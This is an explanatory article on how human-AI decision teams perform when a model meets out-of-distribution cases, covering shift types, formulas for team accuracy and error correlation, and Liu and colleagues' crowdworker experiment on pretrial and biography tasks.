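# Evaluating human-AI teams on out-of-distribution inputs

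## Why human-AI teams are usually tested on familiar data

In research on AI-assisted decisions, a human-AI team consists of a model that gives advice and a person who sees it and then makes the final decision. For example, a judge may look at a risk score before setting bail, or a radiologist may look at a model's reading of a scan. Researchers have run many experiments on whether such advice improves decisions, but they usually test teams on cases much like the model's training data, and the cases teams see in practice are often different.

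A model that predicts whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss a court date might be trained only on defendants aged 25 and over. If the defendant in court is 19, the model still returns a prediction in the usual form, and nothing on the judge's screen shows that the training data included nobody that young. Any weight the model gives to prior arrests was learned from people who had at least seven adult years in which to be arrested, so a clean record may mean less at 19 than at 40. The judge may or may not realise this and discount the prediction. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) built an experiment around this age split, with crowdworkers in place of judges.

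### The random split

The usual procedure in machine learning would never produce that 19-year-old as a test case. A researcher takes one dataset, say the records of 40,000 past defendants, shuffles it and sets aside perhaps a fifth as the test set. The model learns from the rest. Because chance alone decides where each record goes, the test records, though new to the model, have nearly the same mix of ages, charges and outcomes as the training records, and a regularity that holds in one set will nearly always hold in the other.

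Here X is the input (the defendant's record), Y is the label (what the defendant did), and P(X, Y) is how often each combination of the two occurs. Cases from the same P(X, Y) as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and cases from a different one are out-of-distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

It is hard to collect new data from the same distribution as an existing dataset. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* (Groh, 2022) describes how researchers rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labelled photographs. They followed the original collection procedure closely, but the accuracy of existing models still fell by 3% to 15%. Neither sampling error nor any obvious change in the pictures seemed to explain the drop. When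 a single dataset is randomly split into training and test sets, the model isn't tested on even that much novelty.

The standard classification of shifts goes by which part of P(X, Y) changes:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), stays as it was. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones.
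- Label shift is a change in how often each label occurs, P(Y), while cases with a given label look the same as before. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) has the case of a diagnostic model that learned from data in which the disease was rare and then went into use during an outbreak.
- Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X) itself. When the clinical definition of sepsis moved from markers of inflammation to markers of organ failure, the right label for an identical patient could change overnight.

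Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the relation to be learned is intact, because the model only approximates that relation, usually best where training data were plentiful. Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or concept shift also depends on the model's inputs. If age is an input, the 19-year-old is a case of covariate shift. If age is removed, young defendants may be a case of concept shift instead, because the same list of prior arrests now goes with a different risk.

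Butler and colleagues judge that in healthcare several parts of the distribution usually change together. In their hypothetical example, a sepsis model fails at a new hospital, and engineers reweight the data to match the new inputs. This barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitors, so the same patient would produce a different record at each. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

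### Three arms and three differences

To judge what a team achieves, a study needs accuracy figures for people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases. One task in a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In the reanalysis by *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people alone answered 58.2% correctly, the AI 65.0% and the teams 69.3%. The right-hand column below uses invented figures to show how a distribution shift could change the same quantities.

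| | LSAT experiment | Invented shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| AI alone | 65.0 | 50.0 |
| Team | 69.3 | 58.0 |
| Human-AI gap (human minus AI) | −6.8 | +8.2 |
| Accuracy gain (team minus AI) | +4.3 | +8.0 |
| Value of assistance (team minus human) | +11.1 | −0.2 |

The accuracy gain equals the value of assistance plus the human-AI gap, so any two of these differences determine the third. They still measure different things. In the invented column, the accuracy gain has nearly doubled only because the AI got worse, and its advice has become worthless. Someone deciding whether to automate a task needs the accuracy gain, while a hospital that will keep its doctors anyway and is deciding whether to buy the software needs the value of assistance.

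A human-AI team shows complementary performance when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone, as the LSAT teams did. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define this as a yes-or-no property of one dataset, which holds when the team's error is lower than both the human's and the AI's. They add that current formulations don't specify how far the property should survive a distribution shift. A team can therefore have it on the test set and lose it in the clinic without contradicting the original study's results.

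### Why studies stay in-distribution

Human-AI teams are usually tested on familiar data largely because researchers borrow both their procedures and their datasets from machine learning. Liu and colleagues observe that experimenters typically adopt the whole machine-learning procedure, including the random split between training and test data. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 papers and found that the availability of data drives the choice of task. Many studies ask people to predict reoffending because two court datasets are popular. Several ask whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year because an old census-style dataset uses that threshold, which the survey calls outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Hiring gets little attention, despite considerable public concern, because data is lacking. A more recent review,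 *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), still lists hotel reviews, handwritten digits and reoffending among the tasks in use.

Shifted data with known answers are also hard to get. Every test case needs a correct label, and Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point out that labels from after deployment are often late, expensive or missing. In courts, the decision itself can make the label unobservable, because once a judge imposes cash bail, no one can observe what the defendant would have done without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, deal with this by randomising which cases come with an AI recommendation for the judge. Their design can estimate the difference in error rate between the judge with and without the advice, but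 not either error rate by itself, and it gives only upper and lower bounds for comparisons with the AI alone.

Researchers also differ on what counts as OOD. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detecting OOD inputs reserves the term for new classes, such as an animal that is not among the model's possible answers. Other researchers include familiar classes in an unfamiliar style or setting. In an example from Groh, a model that learned from pictures of cows on grass may call a cow on a beach a camel. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) concludes that building an OOD test set requires subjective choices, and considers calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. That is less ambiguous, but it would be a poor basis for a study of teams, because a drop in the AI's accuracy would then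 be part of the definition instead of a finding. An experimenter who uses a random split doesn't have to choose or defend a definition of OOD.

Finally, participants cost money. Liu and colleagues calculated that they needed 216 people for each of six versions of their interface to detect a small effect reliably, or 1,296 people per task. Testing whether advice helps less on unfamiliar cases costs even more, because researchers must estimate the difference between the effect of advice on familiar cases and its effect on unfamiliar ones. If separate groups of people handle each combination of advice and case type, the study needs four groups instead of two, and each group must be twice as large to give the same precision, so the study needs four times as many participants in total. Giving each person both kinds of case avoids most of that expense, but each person then sees fewer familiar cases.

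### What the familiar test set buys, and what it costs

Besides being convenient, ID testing makes experiments easier to control. An experimenter studying whether an explanation helps people use a model's advice wants to hold everything else constant, which is mostly possible on ID cases. The model's accuracy on held-out records is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the cases participants will see, so the experimenter can truthfully tell them that figure. On shifted cases, people may struggle along with the model, as participants did with the younger defendants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so a fall in team accuracy has at least two possible causes.

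Some experimenters go further and set the AI's accuracy themselves. In the first round of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants predicted which university students would drop out, using advice that the researchers had written in advance to be right in 11 of 15 cases. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used stored answers to word puzzles from the language model GPT-4, calibrated to 70% accuracy and identical in every condition. This gives researchers excellent control, but it also removes the training distribution from the study. Researchers decide where the errors in scripted advice fall, whereas a real model's errors may cluster on the kinds of case it has no data about. For example, participants cannot learn to distrust the AI on young defendants if its mistakes are unrelated to age.

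A random split tests the AI in what Liu and colleagues call a best-case scenario. They suspect that this helps explain why human-AI teams so rarely beat the AI alone, a pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues later examined by pooling many experiments. One reason is that an accurate AI leaves less room for improvement. On the two review-reading tasks in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was right 84% of the time, so even a flawless team could add only 16 percentage points. Another possible reason is that people notice more easily that the AI has misapplied a pattern when a case looks unlike the training data. This conjecture is reasonable, but researchers cannot test it with a random split.

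High accuracy also leaves few failures to study. Across all three of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, the AI was wrong on 23 items, and *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* finds that teams did worse than unaided people on every one of them. On the LSAT questions that the AI got right, teams beat unaided people by 24.7 points. The overall benefit of advice therefore depends heavily on how often the advice is right, and it is right most often on an ID test set. Twenty-three items are also weak evidence of what people will do when the model fails often.

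### Models trained on very broad data

Anyone with access to the bail model's training records can look up the youngest defendant in them. A large language model learns from an enormous body of text, usually with no such list to consult, and it is hard to name a topic that the text certainly lacks. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and uses a toy setup instead, in which a small model is trained from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then tested on stories with typing errors added. The researchers know what is OOD for this model because they chose all of its training data.

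Researchers studying full-sized models often define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) relative to something smaller than the training data. In one task in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), the in-distribution prompts quote 10 to 64 words of a book and the OOD prompts quote 128. The longer passage is new relative to the other prompts, but it would hardly be new to a model trained on the book. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle both images and text, estimates novelty directly from the overlap between its unusual images and the training data of open models. The estimated overlap is 5% or less for at least 90% of those models. Closed models' training data are secret, so the evidence that the images are new to them has to be indirect.

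When out-of-distribution data aren't available, researchers can instead use events after the training cutoff, the date at which the model's training data end. The forecasting questions in Byun and Wilder's *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) come close to this, because the answer cannot be in the training data if the event has not yet happened when training ends. The kind of question may still be familiar, since next year's election resembles previous ones. The paper also explains why users have the same problem as researchers. A scientist can ask a language model to predict the results of a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to learn how good the predictions were.

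Rare cases are another substitute for out-of-distribution inputs. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a challenge on detecting early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet in which such changes are uncommon. The challenge addresses label shift, the difference in how common disease is between a development set with many diseased cases and a clinic where nearly everyone is healthy, but an individual tumour may still look just like the ones in the training set.

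New sites are probably the most convincing of the substitutes, because a hospital's private records are unlikely to be in anyone's training data and deployment often involves moving to a new hospital. Differences between sites can also be hard to correct for. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites earlier work in which several leading correction methods failed to improve predictions of in-hospital death across the hospitals of a large intensive-care dataset. However, patients, equipment and record-keeping all change at once, so a fall in accuracy at the new site does not show which of them caused it.

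## What formal analysis predicts when the model's accuracy falls

Part of what happens to a human-AI team on unfamiliar cases is simple arithmetic. Suppose the AI becomes less accurate while the people who use it go on treating its advice as they always have. Team accuracy then depends on three numbers:

- a is the accuracy of the AI alone.
- r is the correction rate, the share of cases with wrong AI advice on which the team's final answer is right.
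- u is the rejection rate, the share of cases with correct AI advice on which the team's final answer is wrong.

The AI is right on a share a of the cases, and the team keeps all but a fraction u of those right answers. On the remaining 1 − a, the team rescues a fraction r. So

team accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)r

and subtracting a gives

accuracy gain = (1 − a)r − au.

The term (1 − a)r is the share of cases in which people correct an AI error, and au is the share in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one. The team beats the AI only if r/u exceeds a/(1 − a), the odds that the AI's advice is right. When the AI is 90% accurate, those odds are nine to one, so people must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 50% accuracy, they only need to be more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer,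 Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives a closely related formal account of how reliance on advice affects the quality of decisions.

Take a team with r = 0.4 and u = 0.2, whose members score 0.60 without help, and let only the AI's accuracy change.

| AI alone | Human alone | Team | Human-AI gap | Accuracy gain | Value of assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.74 | −0.25 | −0.11 | +0.14 |
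| 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.00 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the team goes from 11 points behind the AI to 10 points ahead of it, while the value of assistance falls to zero. The people behave the same way throughout. For every point of accuracy the AI loses, the team loses 1 − r − u, here 0.4 of a point, so the accuracy gain rises by 0.6 of a point and the value of assistance falls by 0.4.

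With these rates, the best arrangement depends on the AI's accuracy. Above two thirds, the AI alone does best. Between one half and two thirds, the team does better than either member alone, and below one half, people do best without the AI's advice. A shift that lowers the AI's accuracy from 85% to 60% would therefore produce complementary performance, but a slightly larger drop, to below 50%, would leave the team doing worse than people alone.

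### Break-even accuracy in real data

AI advice usually raises people's accuracy on cases where the AI is right and lowers it on cases where the AI is wrong. As the AI's accuracy falls, the cases it gets wrong make up a larger share of the total, until at some break-even accuracy the losses cancel the gains.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, supply the numbers for such a calculation. They asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items of the kind that human overseers of AI face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. Without assistance, these committees scored 62.5%, and the language model Sonnet scored 65.3%. In one form of assistance, raters saw up to three candidate answers from the model, each with a short rationale. Committee accuracy rose by 7.3 points on items the model got right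 and fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items it got wrong. Overall accuracy fell slightly, to 61.7%.

Given those two effects, the assistance improves overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 69% of the time, and it was right slightly less often than that. The other form of assistance split each task into subtasks and filled in the ones Gemini was confident about. This raised committee accuracy by 11.5 points where Gemini was right and lowered it by 14.4 points where Gemini was wrong, so it helps overall if Gemini is right more than about 56% of the time. Gemini was right on roughly 63% of items, and overall committee accuracy rose by two points.

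The LSAT experiment described earlier gives a much lower break-even accuracy, near 37%. Teams gained 24.7 points on the questions the AI got right and 11.1 points overall, which implies a loss of about 14 points on the others. The accuracy below which an AI's advice does harm therefore varies a great deal between tasks and interfaces. These thresholds are rough. Shi and colleagues treat their comparisons between conditions as observational, and they scored the model on its standalone answers, which may differ from what raters saw. The calculation also assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as the AI gets worse, but a distribution shift could easily change them.

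### When people's behaviour changes too

A distribution shift may change r, u and unaided human accuracy as well as a. Raising the correction rate r always helps the team, and helps more when the AI is less accurate because there are more errors to correct. In the worked example, raising r by 10 points adds 1.5 points to team accuracy when the AI is 85% accurate and 5 points when it is 50% accurate. Raising the rejection rate u always hurts the team, but hurts less when the AI is less accurate. A 10-point rise in u lowers team accuracy by 8.5 points when the AI is 85% accurate and by 5 points when it is 50% accurate.

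People who grow suspicious of an AI will probably overturn more of its answers, both right and wrong. If the two rates, r and u, rise by the same amount, the team gains only when the AI is wrong more than half the time. General suspicion is thus a poor response to a moderate drop in accuracy, say from 85% to 65%. People need to become more suspicious of the wrong answers in particular. Someone who ignores the advice completely returns to their unaided accuracy, so the assistance neither helps nor hurts them.

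A fall in people's unaided accuracy is harder to judge because it changes the baseline. Suppose that at a = 0.50 the cases are also harder for people, who now score 0.50 alone and correct 30% of the AI's errors instead of 40%. The team's accuracy drops from 0.60 to 0.55, but the case for keeping the AI is stronger because the value of assistance rises from zero to +0.05.

Researchers often report how frequently people follow the AI's advice, but that figure alone doesn't determine how accurate the team is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example where the AI is right on 66.7% of cases and people follow it on 66.7% of cases. The team scores 100% if people override the AI only when it is wrong, and 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

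Correction and rejection rates can also change while the AI's accuracy stays fixed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), every AI was right 66% of the time, but their confidence scores differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A 0.1 increase in AUC was associated with an improvement of about two points in the team's accuracy relative to its better member. If a shift lowers an AI's accuracy and also makes its confidence less informative, people have less information about when to overrule it just when they need it more.

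Some forms of assistance can help people even when the model is wrong. The main dataset in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* comes from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People scored 55.5% alone, and the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39%. Working with it still improved people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points. They even improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. In a conversation, a model with the wrong answer may still supply a useful definition or step, whereas a bare recommendation offers little beyond the answer itself. The break-even figures above come from settings closer to bare recommendations, so they may be too pessimistic for conversational use.

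### Why shared errors limit the team

With one-way advice, people mostly correct an AI's error when they know the right answer to that case themselves. Suppose a person forms an answer, sees the AI's answer and, if the two differ, chooses between them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. The rates r and u also include cases where the two answers agree.

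Let B be the share of cases where the human is right and the AI wrong, and C the share where the AI is right and the human wrong. The difference B − C equals the human-AI gap. If people keep their own answer in the same fraction k of both kinds of disagreement, then

accuracy gain = kB − kC = k × (human-AI gap).

If people are as likely to keep their own answer when it is wrong as when it is right, the team's accuracy is always between the human's and the AI's, however those accuracies change. The team can beat both only if people keep their own answer more often when it is right.

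Even people who chose perfectly could gain no more than B over the AI, and B depends on the error correlation. This is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each case, whether the human errs and whether the AI errs. It is 0 when the errors are independent, and it is 1 when both err on exactly the same cases. When the human and the AI have the same accuracy a and error correlation ρ,

B = a(1 − a)(1 − ρ).

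Suppose the human and the AI are each right 65% of the time, so the accuracy gap between them is zero. If their errors are independent, the human is right and the AI wrong on about 23% of cases, and a team that always chose the correct answer when either member had it would be right 88% of the time. That maximum falls to 79% with an error correlation of 0.4 and to 70% with 0.8. At a correlation of 1, the human adds nothing. A shift that closes the accuracy gap therefore doesn't necessarily make it possible for the team to outperform its members.

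Whether a shift raises or lowers the error correlation presumably depends on its cause. Badly blurred scans would be hard for both the radiologist and the model to read, so more of their errors would coincide. If a new hospital recorded temperatures in Fahrenheit and the model had been trained on Celsius, the model would make mistakes that no doctor would make.

Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between the two models. On 12.7% of all items the unaided committee was right and Sonnet was wrong, so perfect selection between their answers would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. They then tried to capture some of this gain with automatic rules that chose between the human and the AI answer, mostly by comparing confidence. Averaged across 260 configurations, even the rule that did best on the test items scored 0.3 points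 below the better single source.

Assistance may remove some of those differences. When a wrong leading candidate appeared alongside a correct alternative, raters who chose from the list picked the correct one only 11% of the time on a test about lying models and 16% of the time on one about emotional conversations. The raters didn't know which candidate the model ranked highest, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking.

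### Combining two judgements when their quality is known

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, analysed how well an ideal statistical procedure could perform by combining a human's classifications with a model's. The task was to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven or bicycle. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of severity and collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each classification as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, retrained on distorted images to varying degrees, classified the same photographs.

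The model assumes that each classifier, human or machine, has an internal score for every possible label. The true label's score tends to exceed the others by an amount s, which measures the classifier's strength. The scores also contain random noise, which may be correlated between the two classifiers. A person gives only a chosen label and a confidence rating, while a network outputs scores for all 16 labels. The procedure learns the strengths and correlations from images with known answers, then infers the most probable label for each new image.

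The accuracy of any pair rises with a single quantity, which can be called its combined strength D. If the noise in each classifier has a variance of 1, then

- for two humans, D² = 2s_H²/(1 + ρ_HH);
- for two machines, D² = 2s_M²/(1 + ρ_MM);
- for a human and a machine, D² = (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ_HM s_H s_M)/(1 − ρ_HM²).

Here s_H and s_M are the strengths of the human and the machine, and each ρ is the correlation within the pair. Steyvers and colleagues call it complementarity when D for the mixed pair exceeds D for both of the other pairs. This condition tests whether a human gains more from a machine partner than from a human one, and likewise for the machine. Complementary performance, as defined earlier, instead compares a team against one human and one AI.

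They estimated correlations of about 0.4 between humans and machines, 0.7 between humans, and 0.65 to 0.75 between machines. With those figures and the human's strength set at 1, the formulas give D² = 1 for a single human and 1.18 for two humans. A human paired with a machine of equal strength has 1.43. If the machine's strength falls to 0.8, the pair has 1.19, barely better than two humans, and any further decline makes a second person the better partner. At 0.4 the pair has exactly 1.00. The machine's scores still carry some information about the right label, but the human's answer already contains all of it, so the machine contributes nothing. At still lower strengths, an ideal procedure could benefit from subtracting the machine's score to cancel shared noise, but nobody would expect a person to do that.

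As the theory predicted, the experiment's 320 comparisons showed that the mixed pair beat both alternatives only when the difference between human and machine accuracy fell within a relatively narrow band. The band would, in theory, be wider if human and machine predictions were uncorrelated, but it would still have limits. AlexNet, the weakest network, sometimes fell outside the band, and in those cases a second human was more useful.

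Confidence mattered most on the most distorted images. At the heaviest distortion, mixed pairs reached 74.8% accuracy when the procedure used confidence from both sides and corrected for each side's typical mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it used only the labels. At the lightest distortion, the figures were 93.3% and 89.5%.

This analysis gives an upper limit on how well a human-AI team can perform, because a statistical procedure combines the human's and the model's judgments. The procedure also uses labelled examples to learn how accurate each one is. A person facing unfamiliar cases has neither the procedure nor the labelled examples.

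*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives a closed formula for the error correlation above which no combination could help, but the formula holds only near chance accuracy. For two members with the same accuracy a, it reduces to a²/(1 − a). This gives a cut-off of 0.5 at an accuracy of 50%, but 3.2 at 80%, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1.

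### Combining them imperfectly

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes a specific mistake instead of following the ideal procedure. The human and the AI draw on a common pool of clues, and their overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The person treats the AI's view as independent confirmation and so counts the shared clues twice. For example, a doctor makes this mistake by reading an X-ray and becoming more confident because the AI agrees, even though the AI looked at the same X-ray. The value of assistance then equals the new information in the AI's advice minus a penalty for misusing that advice.

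In the main example, two thirds of the AI's information overlaps with the human's. The measure of the AI's quality is its precision, which is higher when its signal is less noisy, and the human's precision is set at 1. The AI alone does best when its precision is above about 1.10, the assisted human does best between 0.68 and 1.10, and below 0.68 the human does better without advice. A deteriorating AI passes through the same three stages as in the worked example, although here people adjust how much weight they give it. When less than half of the AI's information overlaps with the human's, the advice helps at any level of precision.

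That last result depends on the person knowing how precise the AI is. Suppose there is no overlap, and the AI's precision drops from 1 to 0.25. In the same model, a person who notices the drop and reduces the weight on the advice has an expected squared error of 0.44, compared with 0.50 unaided. A person who doesn't notice and keeps the old weight has an error of 0.67, which is worse than ignoring the advice, even though the advice still contains information the person lacks.

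### Not knowing how good the advice is

A user who suspects a shift is in a more complicated position than either of those two people, because they know that the AI may have got worse but not by how much. Byun and Wilder ask when such a person can still use the advice safely. In their basic model, the person predicts an unknown quantity, such as the effect of an experiment, and the penalty is the squared error. The person has their own signal and one from the AI. They know how reliable their own signal is and how closely the two signals move together, since they can easily compare the AI's forecasts with their own. They know only a range for how closely the AI's signal follows the truth.

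A rule for using the advice is safe if it does no worse than the person's own best prediction anywhere in that range and does better somewhere in it. If the range were a single known value, nearly any AI's advice could be used safely, because the person could work out how much the AI adds to their own signal and weight it accordingly. The advice would then help whenever it contained anything new and relevant.

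When the range includes more than one possible AI, Byun and Wilder first prove that a safe rule exists if the AI's signal has at least some minimum positive covariance with the truth and the AI's errors are not positively correlated with the human's. The rule takes the part of the AI's signal that the human's own signal doesn't predict and adds a small multiple of it to the human's prediction. The multiple is small enough to suit the worst AI in the range, so the rule never gives the AI's signal too much weight, but it gives a better AI's signal less weight than would be ideal.

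When errors are positively correlated, the exact condition for a safe rule of this kind to exist is

γ < δ × (share of the human signal's variance that is noise).

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's signal and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the human's and the AI's errors. The AI must be good enough, and the human bad enough, to make up for the errors they share. If an expert's own signal contains little noise, the right-hand side is close to zero, so even slightly correlated errors rule out a guarantee.

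A possible shift makes the condition harder to meet because it lowers δ and raises γ. The person can see how closely the AI's signal and their own move together, and this agreement must come either from the truth both signals track or from errors they share. If the AI may now track the truth less closely, δ falls, and more of the observed agreement may be shared error, so γ rises. Substituting one into the other reduces the condition to the requirement that the AI's signal have a higher covariance with the truth than with the human's signal, even in the worst case.

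For example, suppose half the variance of the human's signal is noise and the covariance between the two signals is 0.30. If the AI's covariance with the truth is at least 0.40, then γ is 0.10 and the limit is 0.20, so a safe rule exists. If a shift means that covariance could be as low as 0.30, then γ and the limit are both 0.15, and the guarantee disappears. The AI may be as good as before, but the person can't rule out that it has become worse, even if it often agrees with them.

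Byun and Wilder then measured error correlations in two collections of forecasts. On ForecastBench, which contains questions about future events and data, people's errors and those of the language model GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96. On 43 social science survey experiments, the correlation between people's errors and those of the smaller GPT-5-mini was 0.22. Prompts meant to make the models err differently from people, for instance by telling them to reason in another way, turned a positive correlation negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset. That prompt told the model to give deliberately contrarian forecasts for the survey experiments.

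The very high correlation for ForecastBench probably overstates how alike the judgements are. When two forecasters both put an event at 60%, they make the same error whether or not it happens, so part of the correlation reflects the unpredictability of events. The raw human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.51, while answering 50% to every question would have given at most 0.25. This suggests a problem with how forecasts were matched to outcomes, which could push human and model errors in the same direction. The survey experiments, where the correlation was modest, are better evidence that positive correlation is common.

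Byun and Wilder's last test addresses distribution shift directly, by checking whether weights for human and AI forecasts learned on topics with known outcomes also work on a new topic. They left out one topic at a time, fitted the weights on all the others and measured the squared error on the topic left out. For comparison, they fitted weights on half of that topic's own data and tested them on the other half.

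Using weights from other topics did no harm on some topics. For questions about prices, it reduced the error from 0.34 with the topic's own weights to 0.18, perhaps because the other topics supplied more data. For survey experiments on agenda setting, the error was nearly the same either way, and for those on gender norms and transgender rights, it was slightly lower with weights from other topics. But the error rose by about half for experiments on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, and it was more than six times as large for experiments on immigration attitudes and on race and ethnicity.

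Changes in how closely human and AI forecasts move together can be observed before outcomes are known, but they did not reliably show which topics would go wrong. On ForecastBench, the price questions had by far the largest change, yet the borrowed weights did best on them.

This test compares two ways of combining human and AI forecasts, so it can't show whether either combination beat the human alone. The AI may still have been useful on a topic where error increased sixfold, and it may never have helped on a topic where error didn't increase. Many of the topics also contain few experiments, since the 43 survey experiments are divided among ten of them. The test does show that a weighting of human and AI judgement can be right for one set of topics and badly wrong for another, even when the people and the model stay the same.

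## An experiment comparing familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks

Formulas can't show how much accuracy people and models actually lose on unfamiliar cases, or whether people then treat the advice differently. Liu and colleagues set out to measure both, in what they describe as the first attempt to build distribution shift into an experiment on human-AI decisions. (Chiang and Yin ran a related experiment at about the same time, in which people knew about the shift.) The experiment used three tasks:

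- In ICPSR, participants make the pretrial prediction described earlier, about rearrest or a missed court date. The data come from the US Department of Justice and cover 40,551 people arrested between 1990 and 2009. Participants see each defendant's gender, age, race, prior arrests, prior convictions, any earlier failure to appear in court, and type of offence.
- In COMPAS, participants predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The dataset has 7,214 defendants and lists similar attributes, including juvenile offences. It became popular with researchers after the news organisation ProPublica published an article on machine bias.
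- In BIOS, participants read a short online biography and decide whether the person is a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. The researchers picked these five professions from 29 because a classifier tended to confuse them. The dataset has 205,360 biographies.

### Making some cases unfamiliar

To create the shift, the researchers sorted each dataset by one attribute, cut it into ten equal bins and kept some bins out of training as the OOD cases. These were defendants under 25 in ICPSR, defendants under 26 in COMPAS and biographies shorter than 281 characters in BIOS. The researchers also tried splitting by gender but rejected it because the AI's accuracy differed between the two groups by only one point in ICPSR and three in BIOS.

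The model was a linear classifier, which gives each attribute or word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. The experiment used 70% of the cases in the familiar bins for training, 10% for tuning, and 20% as ID test cases. The model applies the same weights to cases outside the range of its training data. In COMPAS, for example, age had a negative weight, so the model's risk estimate keeps rising as age drops below that range. The model might therefore predict that most of these younger defendants will reoffend.

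The researchers balanced the outcomes in the test set, so that half of the younger defendants and half of the older ones had reoffended or violated the terms of their release. Guessing would therefore score 50% in both recidivism tasks (ICPSR and COMPAS). If younger defendants reoffend more often than older ones, the base rate in court would differ when a model trained on one group is used on the other. Balancing removed this label shift from the experiment.

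### Six groups of participants

Participants were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They worked through a few training examples, then judged ten ID cases and ten OOD cases, drawn at random from pools of 180 each. The interface did not show them how similar a case was to the model's training data.

Each task had six groups of 216 people. A group's name gives the help it received during training, then the help it received while judging the 20 cases:

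- None/None had no contact with the AI at all.
- Static/None and Interactive/None saw the AI's predictions and explanations in training but decided without them.
- Static/Static, Interactive/Static and Interactive/Interactive also saw the AI's prediction for each case they judged.

Static help highlighted the attributes or words that mattered most to the prediction. Interactive help also let people change a defendant's attributes, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed.

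Liu and colleagues call all six groups human-AI teams. The term usually means that a person sees the AI's advice before deciding, which happened only in the last three groups. Below, those three are the advised groups and the other three are the unadvised groups.

### Accuracy without help

The None/None group provides the accuracy of people alone. The AI's figures are for the cases this group saw.

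| Task | AI, ID | AI, OOD | Human, ID | Human, OOD | Gap, ID | Gap, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 | −7.5 | +0.9 |
| COMPAS | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 | −5.5 | −1.6 |
| BIOS | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 | −20.6 | −8.2 |

The human-AI gap shrank in all three tasks and reversed in one by less than a point. The two tables together show how much of the change came from the AI getting worse and how much came from people getting better.

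| Task | Change in AI accuracy | Change in human accuracy | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | −13.4 | −5.0 | +8.4 |
| COMPAS | −9.4 | −5.5 | +3.9 |
| BIOS | −7.5 | +4.9 | +12.4 |

In the recidivism tasks, people, like the AI, did worse on the younger defendants. This offset more than a third of the effect of the AI's decline on the gap in ICPSR and more than half of it in COMPAS. In BIOS, people did better on the unfamiliar cases, which accounts for about 40% of the change in the gap. As a result, the gap changed most in BIOS, even though the AI's performance fell least there.

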